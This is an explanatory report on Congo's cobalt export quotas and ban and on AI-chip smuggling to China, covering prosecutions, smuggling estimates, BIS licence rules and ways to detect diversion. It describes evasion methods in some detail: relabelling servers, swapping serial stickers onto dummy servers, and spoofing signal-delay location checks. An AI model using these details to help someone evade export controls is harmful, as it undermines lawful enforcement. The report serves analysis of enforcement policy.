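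A miner with a quota still has to clear each cargo. It notifies the authorities, prepares batches for sampling and waits for a laboratory to certify the quality and volume, according to Bizcommunity's *Glencore first miner to export cobalt under new DRC quotas* (2025). It must then pay a 10% royalty and show proof of payment before the cargo can move. Miners complained that the procedures were unclear and that the prepayment might be illegal, Reuters reported in *Congo miners urge urgent talks to clear cobalt export backlog* (2025).

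In June 2026, the regulator ordered miners to forfeit any export quota they had not shipped by the end of the month. A long queue at Kasumbalesa could therefore make a miner lose quota as well as time.

The largest producers responded differently. CMOC planned to produce up to 120,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2026 despite a quota of 31,200, according to Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026). It gets cobalt cheaply from the ore it mines for copper, so stockpiling almost 90,000 tonnes made sense to the company. The Canadian Mining Journal reports that Glencore, which had a quota of 22,800 tonnes, cut its output by 52% in the first nine months of the year, leaving more cobalt dissolved in its processing plants.

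Congo wanted higher cobalt prices and got them for a while. At the early-2025 price of about $21,000 a tonne, 230,000 tonnes of cobalt metal would have been worth $4.8 billion. At the early-2026 price of $56,414, the 87,000 tonnes that miners could sell would have been worth $4.9 billion. Congo could therefore have earned about as much from little more than a third of the cobalt. These totals use metal prices, and the hydroxide that Congo exports usually sells for less.

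By 23 November 2026 the price had fallen to $33,080 a tonne, making the same 87,000 tonnes worth $2.9 billion. Congo then banned all cobalt exports from 30 November until further notice. Its regulator blamed weaker demand and growing stocks, according to the Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). The ban includes cargoes that had permission but hadn't left the country.

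This ban applies to every destination, so sending cobalt through a third country is not a legal way around it. Smuggling on a useful scale would also be difficult, because a year's quota of 96,600 tonnes of cobalt equates to about 322,000 tonnes of hydroxide, enough to fill more than 10,000 trucks. Congo plans to review the ban after four months, around the end of March 2027, but exports will resume only if the regulator separately decides to allow them.

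## How AI chips are diverted to China

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers can still move AI servers openly for most of the trip, because the same servers can lawfully go to many other countries, whereas gallium smugglers have to hide the metal before it leaves China. Typically, a company outside China buys the servers, and the seller ships them to a country where the buyer is allowed to have them. Someone else then takes them over and sends them to China under new papers, which is illegal without a licence.

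### The main prosecutions

Most of the detail about this trade comes from prosecutors, whose complaints and indictments are accusations. A defendant's guilty plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American cases, with some guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

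| Case | What prosecutors describe | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024–25, at least $510 million of them diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers, 2023–24 | Arrested on 1 October 2026; allegations only |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported, 2024–25 | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
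| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Janford | 400 older chips exported; two later shipments stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million; the purchases apparently fell through | Three people charged |

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a contractor, Willy Sun, with conspiring to divert its servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors give a figure for only one diversion, of at least $510 million of servers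 in about three weeks of April and May 2025, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in the US court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but a jury would still have to decide whether Liaw took part.

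Operation Gatekeeper is a U.S. government investigation into AI chip smuggling, based in Texas. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The case involves $160 million worth of chips, including some that Hsu tried to export but couldn't. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The two other defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

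Lui owned a small California technology company, Earthmade Computer. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors in most of the other cases describe the customers only as companies or buyers in China.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged eight of nine defendants with breach of trust and document forgery, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwanese courts don't enforce American export rules, which may explain the choice of charges. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers that reached China would have held 592 chips.

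### The buyer

A server maker checks that a new customer is a real company, asks what it wants the servers for, and obtains a signed end-user statement. Many honest customers would look suspicious in these checks, because companies that rent out AI chips are often only a year or two old and distributors may buy stock before they have found a buyer.

Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal, was a front for buying Nvidia chips. In FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US Attorney asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. The company should have been easier to spot, but its supplier was an Alabama electronics company whose owner is also a defendant, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial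 Intelligence Technology* (2025). If the charge is true, the supplier was the only company in a position to question the buyer, and its owner did not want to.

Hao Global had a better cover because Hsu had founded it in 2014, so a search of the company register would have shown a ten-year-old firm. It was inactive until October 2024, when it started buying restricted chips while operating from a vacant office suite.

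Insiders can help a suspicious buyer pass a company's checks. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang told the Southeast Asian company what to order and helped it prepare false records to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. In the Keelung case, an Nvidia manager (a different Chang) allegedly authorised the release of the chips. Other defendants allegedly created fake websites, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

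The Associated Press also reports that staff must visit the customer for any sale of more than eight high-end servers. One batch in the Keelung case went through a company that the defendants had set up in Japan. It contained exactly eight servers, the most a buyer could order without a visit, though that could be a coincidence.

Sellers catch some false buyers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case in which three people allegedly tried to buy servers for shipment to China through Thailand. According to The Daily Signal, they used the names of Thai companies as purchasers, and Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities. The deal appeared to have collapsed by February 2024.

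### The first destination

Malaysia and Singapore have many real data centres. In 2023 and 2024, when Lui was allegedly shipping servers there, exporting them to either country did not require a US licence, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million*. The Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for the two countries only in November 2026, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

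One of Lui's orders, placed in January 2024, was for 27 servers at a total of $7.6 million, which went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. An officer who opened the crates at the airport would have had little to notice, because they could have held the right number of servers, bound for a permitted country. The alleged lie was about who would use the servers after they arrived. Investigators later found an email to a Malaysian government official that allegedly confirmed a buyer in China had received all 27.

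Many of the Super Micro servers allegedly went from American assembly plants to the company's own facilities in Taiwan, and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia. These first two trips would have looked ordinary. Companies routinely move stock between their own sites, so customs officers could not have learned from the first trip where the servers would go next.

Some schemes start with a domestic sale, which needs no export licence. Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina and acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the United States without an export licence. He then labelled them "Computer Servers" on the shipping papers and sent them to Hong Kong through Singapore. In the Keelung case, the paperwork allegedly listed all 130 servers as staying in Taiwan, according to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. Sixteen went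 straight to China, 50 went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, and 56 never left Taiwan.

Domestic schemes are riskier in one respect, because the smuggler has to get the chips past the exporting country's customs. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta in February 2025. A smuggler who ships to a permitted country first faces that risk abroad, where American agents have much less power to stop a cargo.

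### The warehouse

Honest cargo often changes hands or waits in storage after it lands, so a warehouse full of unopened AI servers is a normal sight.

In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels at warehouses in the United States and replaced them with labels naming a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

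Repacking has innocent uses, such as replacing a damaged crate or removing a famous brand name that might attract thieves. A fictitious manufacturer's name is harder to explain, but a freight handler would have to look it up to discover that it was false.

Payments can reveal a smuggling scheme more clearly than shipments. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies don't normally pay for the servers they move. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that came from China, and the Janford defendants allegedly received $3.89 million. Banks had records of these transfers and carriers had records of the cargo, but neither would normally see the other's.

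### The last leg

A diverted server is shipped onward, usually with a new shipper's name on the waybill, instead of staying in a data centre. A shipment from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong, for example, may need an American licence, but the exporter files no American declaration for the flight. Hong Kong's airport handles more air cargo than almost any other, much of it electronics, so a few boxes of computer equipment don't stand out.

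The smugglers then have to account for the servers if anyone checks. Super Micro's auditors visited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw dummies, non-working copies of machines that were already in China.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and a broker allegedly loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers couldn't expose this trick because the boxes were real and the stickers carried the expected numbers.

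Lui's order works out at $282,000 per server. At that price, $510 million would have bought about 1,800 servers, fairly close to the 2,107 that the auditors counted. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which looks too low unless the servers were much more expensive.

### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist relied on partial evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, and on assumptions about how much those reports missed.

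The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved in the deals. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. A chip cost about $35,000 in Lui's servers, if each held eight, and about $55,000 in a GB300 rack. At those prices, $1 billion would have bought roughly 18,000 to 28,000 chips. At that pace, a year's total would be 70,000 to 115,000, which is below the CNAS median but well within its range.

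At the same range of prices, the CNAS median is worth about $5 billion to $8 billion. The United States imports more than twice that much hardware from Taiwan and Mexico every month.

The prosecutions cover far fewer chips. Converting the sums at $35,000 per chip gives the following rough totals for what prosecutors say reached China:

| Case | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Super Micro, the $510 million only | 14,500 |
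| Greg Lui | 8,500 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu's shipments | 1,400 |
| Keelung | 600 |
| Janford | 400 |
| Total | about 25,000 |

If everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro went to China, the total rises to about 82,000. Either way, these shipments were spread over two years or more, while CNAS's figure of 140,000 covers only one year.

Even so, the cases make the bottom of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips, look too low. Lui allegedly sold about 8,500 chips over 2023 and 2024. If most of those sales were in 2024, one small California company would account for most of the 10,000. The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment falls within the same three months as the Financial Times figure of $1 billion, so either one buyer accounted for about half of the trade that spring or the trade was much larger than $1 billion.

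Court records are not enough to determine the total number of diverted chips, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught. The total would be 50,000 if the 25,000 chips investigators have found are half of those diverted, and half a million if they are a twentieth.

The smugglers who get caught are also probably not typical. Every case described here involved a company, warehouse or defendant in the United States or Taiwan. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who buys from a local distributor and sells to a customer in Shenzhen leaves much less evidence for the FBI to find and is harder to arrest.

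Prosecutions also come late. The payments to Earthmade that prosecutors cite ended in October 2024, and the grand jury indicted Lui nearly two years later, on 29 September 2026. At that pace, charges over chips smuggled in late 2026 would appear in late 2028. A rise in arrests this year may therefore reflect only older shipments.

These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Those chips never enter China, so a count of smuggled hardware is a poor measure of how much foreign computing power Chinese companies can use.

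### What Nvidia and Super Micro reply

Neither company is a defendant in the American Super Micro case. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and an attempt to evade its controls. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. After the Keelung indictment, it said the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities.

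The allegations partly support this account. Thousands of dummy servers were allegedly used to fool a compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if the team had been in on the scheme. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the Keelung prosecutors also said that the defendants knew Nvidia and Super Micro had "rigorous internal control procedures" and colluded to defeat them. But the accused include a co-founder who sat on Super Micro's board, so if the charges are true, at least one of the company's leaders knew about the scheme.

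*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tough policy towards China, concludes that the industry can't be left to police itself. The collapsed Thai order is a counterexample, since both companies reported it. Their controls seem to work better against outsiders than insiders. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and its board.

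Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile. After the Janford arrests, its spokesman John Rizzo said that data centres are too large and complex to build easily from smuggled parts, and that Nvidia won't support or repair restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). After Lui's arrest, the company called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically" (Cybernews, *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*).

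That argument is more convincing for the largest systems than for small ones. The court cases involve loose chips and individual servers, not liquid-cooled racks. But a buyer can run many eight-chip servers in an ordinary data centre. Smuggled servers are less valuable without access to repairs but still useful, and buyers who pay hundreds of millions of dollars for them presumably expect them to work.

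### Whether legal sales and Chinese chips would end the trade

A Chinese company that could buy an Nvidia chip legally would have little reason to buy one from a smuggler without a warranty. In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. On the same day, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case in which many of the chips were H200s. The US Attorney in Houston compared the difference between the smuggled chips and the weaker models approved for export to the difference between "shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet", but the H200 decision meant that one of the smuggled models would be allowed too.

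Approval removes the profit from smuggling only if the approved chips arrive, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approval also did not cover the newer B300, the chip in the Keelung servers. If legal supply stays a generation behind, smugglers can still sell the latest models.

Chinese-made chips could reduce demand for longer. After the Janford arrests, Maruccia wrote that Chinese authorities had reportedly told technology companies to stop using foreign processors, and concluded that the smuggling had effectively ended. The Keelung case suggests this was premature. Nvidia began shipping the B300 only in mid-2025, so buyers in China were still paying for smuggled chips around the time of that instruction or later. A company that still wants Nvidia's chips now has to hide them from its own government as well.

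High rents for legal computing may also draw some servers away from smugglers. At November's reserved price of $5.02 per chip-hour, an eight-chip B300 server earns about $350,000 a year, which is most of what it cost. An owner in Malaysia with electricity and customers can earn that without risking prison, so a Chinese buyer would have to offer considerably more than the list price. A front company with a rented warehouse but no data centre can't earn rent, so it will still sell to the highest bidder.

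## Enforcing chip export controls along the route

Many of the servers in the American smuggling cases went first to a country that the seller could supply without a licence. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply such servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also limits how much computing power data centres outside the United States can rent to Chinese companies, which had been using chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy.

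### Who now needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to these countries, or resells them within one, now needs a licence. About 45 countries now have such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

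In the five new countries, buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company would need one. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report that lists the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing power and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026).

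Smugglers could use an American front company to claim the exemption for a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, although the monthly reports would now give BIS a record of what the company received. Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade, which all feature in the smuggling cases, were American companies.

Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), most shipments of advanced chips need a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval. Shipments need no licence if the buyer and all end users are on a list of approved entities. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the same list limits another exception the country gained in July, so the upgrade mainly benefits the listed entities.

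| Buyer | Licence for advanced AI chips | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia | Not needed if the supplier reports monthly | – |
| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Needed | Case by case |
| Approved entity in the UAE | Not needed | – |
| Other buyer in the UAE | Needed | Presumption of approval |
| Chinese company, in any country | Needed | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some weaker chips |
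| Data centre outside the US that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Needed | Case by case |

The last row applies even to approved UAE entities and American-owned data centres abroad.

### What 12 million TPP means

BIS sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which the chip tariff also uses. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

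The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. The same limit equals 223 of the newer B300 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Three GB300 racks are just under the limit, and four exceed it.

Four racks cost about $16 million and draw about 560 kilowatts, which is very little power for an AI data centre. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 70 racks. But the new limit applies only to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so a large data centre can serve some Chinese customers without a licence.

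TPP measures arithmetic speed but not the connections between chips, so a cluster of 700 H100s has the same TPP as 700 scattered across separate sites. The cluster is much better for training a large model. The rule partly addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as one system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

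BIS also says a 2023 rule already requires a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A company renting 300 of a site's 500 H100s would exceed that share with less than 12 million TPP, while one renting 2,000 of 20,000 would have well over 12 million TPP but only a tenth of the site's chips.

The new limit also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the supplier files a report. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported.

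#### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

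BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is also disputed. It implies that some data centres broke the law by renting chips to Chinese companies in ways the industry had thought legal, and BIS has told violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable".

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500 points out that the rule doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence by then.

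### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign foundry to make it. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after researchers found a chip matching one of Sophgo's orders inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

BIS requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the chip's designer or the designer's parent is in China, another restricted country or one of the five newly added countries. Generally, the designer must either have BIS approval or qualify as "authorised" under BIS's criteria.

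Foundries and packagers need a licence to ship controlled chips to any country if the designer is not authorised and lacks approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised and so need BIS's approval. A phone-chip designer in Singapore may also have to provide more evidence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

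### What a seller has to ask

Enforcement begins with the seller. Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, the seller must now obtain the operator's checks on its own customers, including whether any have Chinese owners. If the operator can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

Sellers can act faster than the government. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025, according to a government statement quoted in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed until November 2026 to its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Before then, other sellers who checked this public list would not have found Megaspeed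 on it.

#### Testing an order against the buyer's electricity

A seller can also check whether the buyer has enough electricity for what it ordered:

P = (V / c) × p × f

- P is the power the order needs.
- V is the value of the order.
- c is the price of one server.
- p is the power one server draws.
- f is an allowance for cooling and other losses.

The unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case was OBON, a Bangkok company, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. OBON bought about $2.5 billion of servers. At $282,000 each, the price in Greg Lui's order, that is about 8,900 servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the servers would need up to about 89 megawatts, or about 106 megawatts with 20% added for cooling and losses.

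Newer servers cost more but also draw more power, so the result hardly depends on the server model. At an assumed $400,000 and 14 kilowatts each, the same money buys 6,250 servers that need 105 megawatts.

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg reached a similar figure of 100 megawatts and said OBON didn't have that much data-centre space. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, so if the national total was 300 megawatts, OBON would have needed about a third of it. The officials said Nvidia should have noticed.

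Nvidia replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America" and that a start-up can use the servers to raise money and secure data-centre space. A buyer may order servers before its data centre is ready, and a distributor may have no data centre at all.

At 8% interest, $2.5 billion of idle servers would cost about $550,000 a day, so an honest buyer would normally have a lease or a power contract before taking delivery. Asking to see one would have taken little effort. A missing contract is a good reason to hold the shipment until the buyer explains, though it doesn't prove diversion.

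The test is much less useful for small orders. All 130 servers in the Keelung case would need only about 2 megawatts, which a buyer could easily find in an existing data centre.

### From the licence to the airport

A licence application lets officials ask about a buyer before the chips leave. For the five new countries, officials consider national security, how well the country enforces its own export rules and how closely it works with BIS. If the November rule had applied in 2024, OBON would have needed licences, and an official could have asked where it planned to install the servers.

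Licence approval depends heavily on documents. In fiscal 2025, BIS made 54 pre-licence checks on buyers across all controlled products, according to annual report figures in Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. A dishonest buyer with good paperwork was therefore unlikely to face an inspection at this stage.

The exporter then files a declaration with a code for the licence or exception it is using. The notice *New BIS License Type C75* introduced one such code for sales of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single user. The November rule abolished that exception, so officers can now query any shipment that uses the code. A false declaration is harder to spot when a smuggler describes the chips as ordinary computer parts and claims to need no licence.

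US authorities detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, counting all controlled goods, not only chips. Later in the route, US authorities depend on foreign customs services, such as Malaysia's.

### End-use checks after delivery

In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries, including 1,786 on delivered goods. Its officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of them.

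Sources disagree on how many officers did these checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number posted abroad at 25, while RedState, citing The Atlantic, refers to about a dozen agents overseas. Each officer would have done about 65 checks a year if there were 25 of them, or about 135 if there were a dozen. Either workload leaves only a few days per check, including travel and paperwork.

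Better checks could make up for some of this. In the Super Micro case, inspectors allegedly saw real serial numbers on dummy servers. An officer who switches a server on can read the identity stored in its chips, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

The officer would need to test only a few machines. If a share s of the servers are dummies and the officer tests n at random, the chance of finding no dummies is roughly (1 − s)ⁿ. If a quarter are dummies, testing ten gives a 94% chance of finding at least one.

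Electricity bills would be another good check. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors counted would have drawn about 21 megawatts at full load, whereas dummy servers draw nothing. A buyer could claim that the machines had not been installed yet, but that excuse would become less believable every month.

### Penalties and the people to impose them

BIS's penalties have risen sharply, but a few large cases account for most of the increase. Criminal and civil penalties came to about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, $95 million came from Cadence, an American chip-design software company. BIS imposed more than $258 million in penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. Nearly all of that evidently came from a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, reported in Mondaq's *Export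 Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

Neither case involved smuggled AI servers. Large fines can make an established company more careful, but a front company can close before it pays. Prison is a more serious threat to the people who run it. BIS's investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies in fiscal 2025.

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. The bureau's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress that this was too low to deter offenders, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

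BIS is small for an agency that polices dual-use trade worldwide. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024 and found that the agency had no long-term plan for its workforce. The Atlantic reported that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents.

| Resource | Recent level | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
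| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | 40 more |

The request would also pay for 57 analysts and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that investigators had more leads than they could handle. Even if Congress provides the money, hiring and training new agents will take months.

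The department has also used some of its agents, three or four at a time, as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to former officials quoted by The Atlantic. The department said the assignments were temporary and cited threats against him. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a smuggling case. On 20 November, the department's inspector general began reviewing how BIS oversees advanced chips.

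### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip could report its own location, but its owner could falsify the report. The time a signal takes to reach the chip and return is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The distance between them can be at most:

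d = v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

The method can rule out locations. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because network congestion can delay a reply even from the next building.

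A reply within 10 milliseconds places a chip within 1,000 km of the landmark server, which isn't precise enough near the Chinese border. A circle of that radius around Bangkok reaches into the Chinese province of Yunnan, so a chip in Thailand would have to reply faster. A reply within 5 milliseconds would place it within 500 km of Bangkok, well short of China. Using several landmarks in different cities can narrow the area further.

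A smuggler with a fast radio link could pass the 1,000 km location check with a chip up to 1,500 km away, because radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another machine near the landmark. An owner can also disconnect the chip from the internet, and the seller would then know that it had stopped answering but not where it was.

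Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it, so BIS would still need information about the data centre's customers.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that uses signal delay to estimate where its chips are. Location checks were still voluntary early that month. Congress was then considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips and require sellers to report suspected diversion. A House committee advanced several bills on export controls in April 2026, some of them about advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

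### What lawful buyers pay

Chip smuggling may be large enough to justify considerable inconvenience. Bloomberg found that operators in western China were building data centres for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and US officials now believe that at least that many have reached the country, Engadget reported. The November rule should make it much harder for unknown companies in Southeast Asia to buy chips in large quantities. Smugglers may instead use American front companies or route chips through countries that still need no licence, such as Japan, which featured in the Keelung case.

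Lawful buyers in the five countries will have to wait for licences. BIS already had a backlog, and its budget request contains no plan to reduce it, according to *More Guards, No Guides*. The article also cites reports that BIS put some applications on hold in 2025 and told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry.

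If a Malaysian company had to wait 60 days for a rack, it would lose about $500,000 in rental income, or an eighth of the rack's price. Because chips are scarce, the seller could send the rack to another customer, so the computing power wouldn't necessarily go unused. But the Malaysian company would have an empty building, and its American competitors in Malaysia would have a considerable advantage.

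The rule also halts some shipments that never pass through the United States. A Taiwanese server maker can't send B300 servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre until BIS grants a licence. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can continue without a licence only if they arrive within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The effect on South Korea's memory makers should be smaller, because the data-centre control excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Samsung's foundry, however, has the same duty as TSMC to check chip designers.

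Host governments are adding their own rules. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Disclosure would mean more paperwork for honest operators, but it would give Malaysian officials the figures they need for the power test. Malaysia also has a reason to cooperate, since the United States has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

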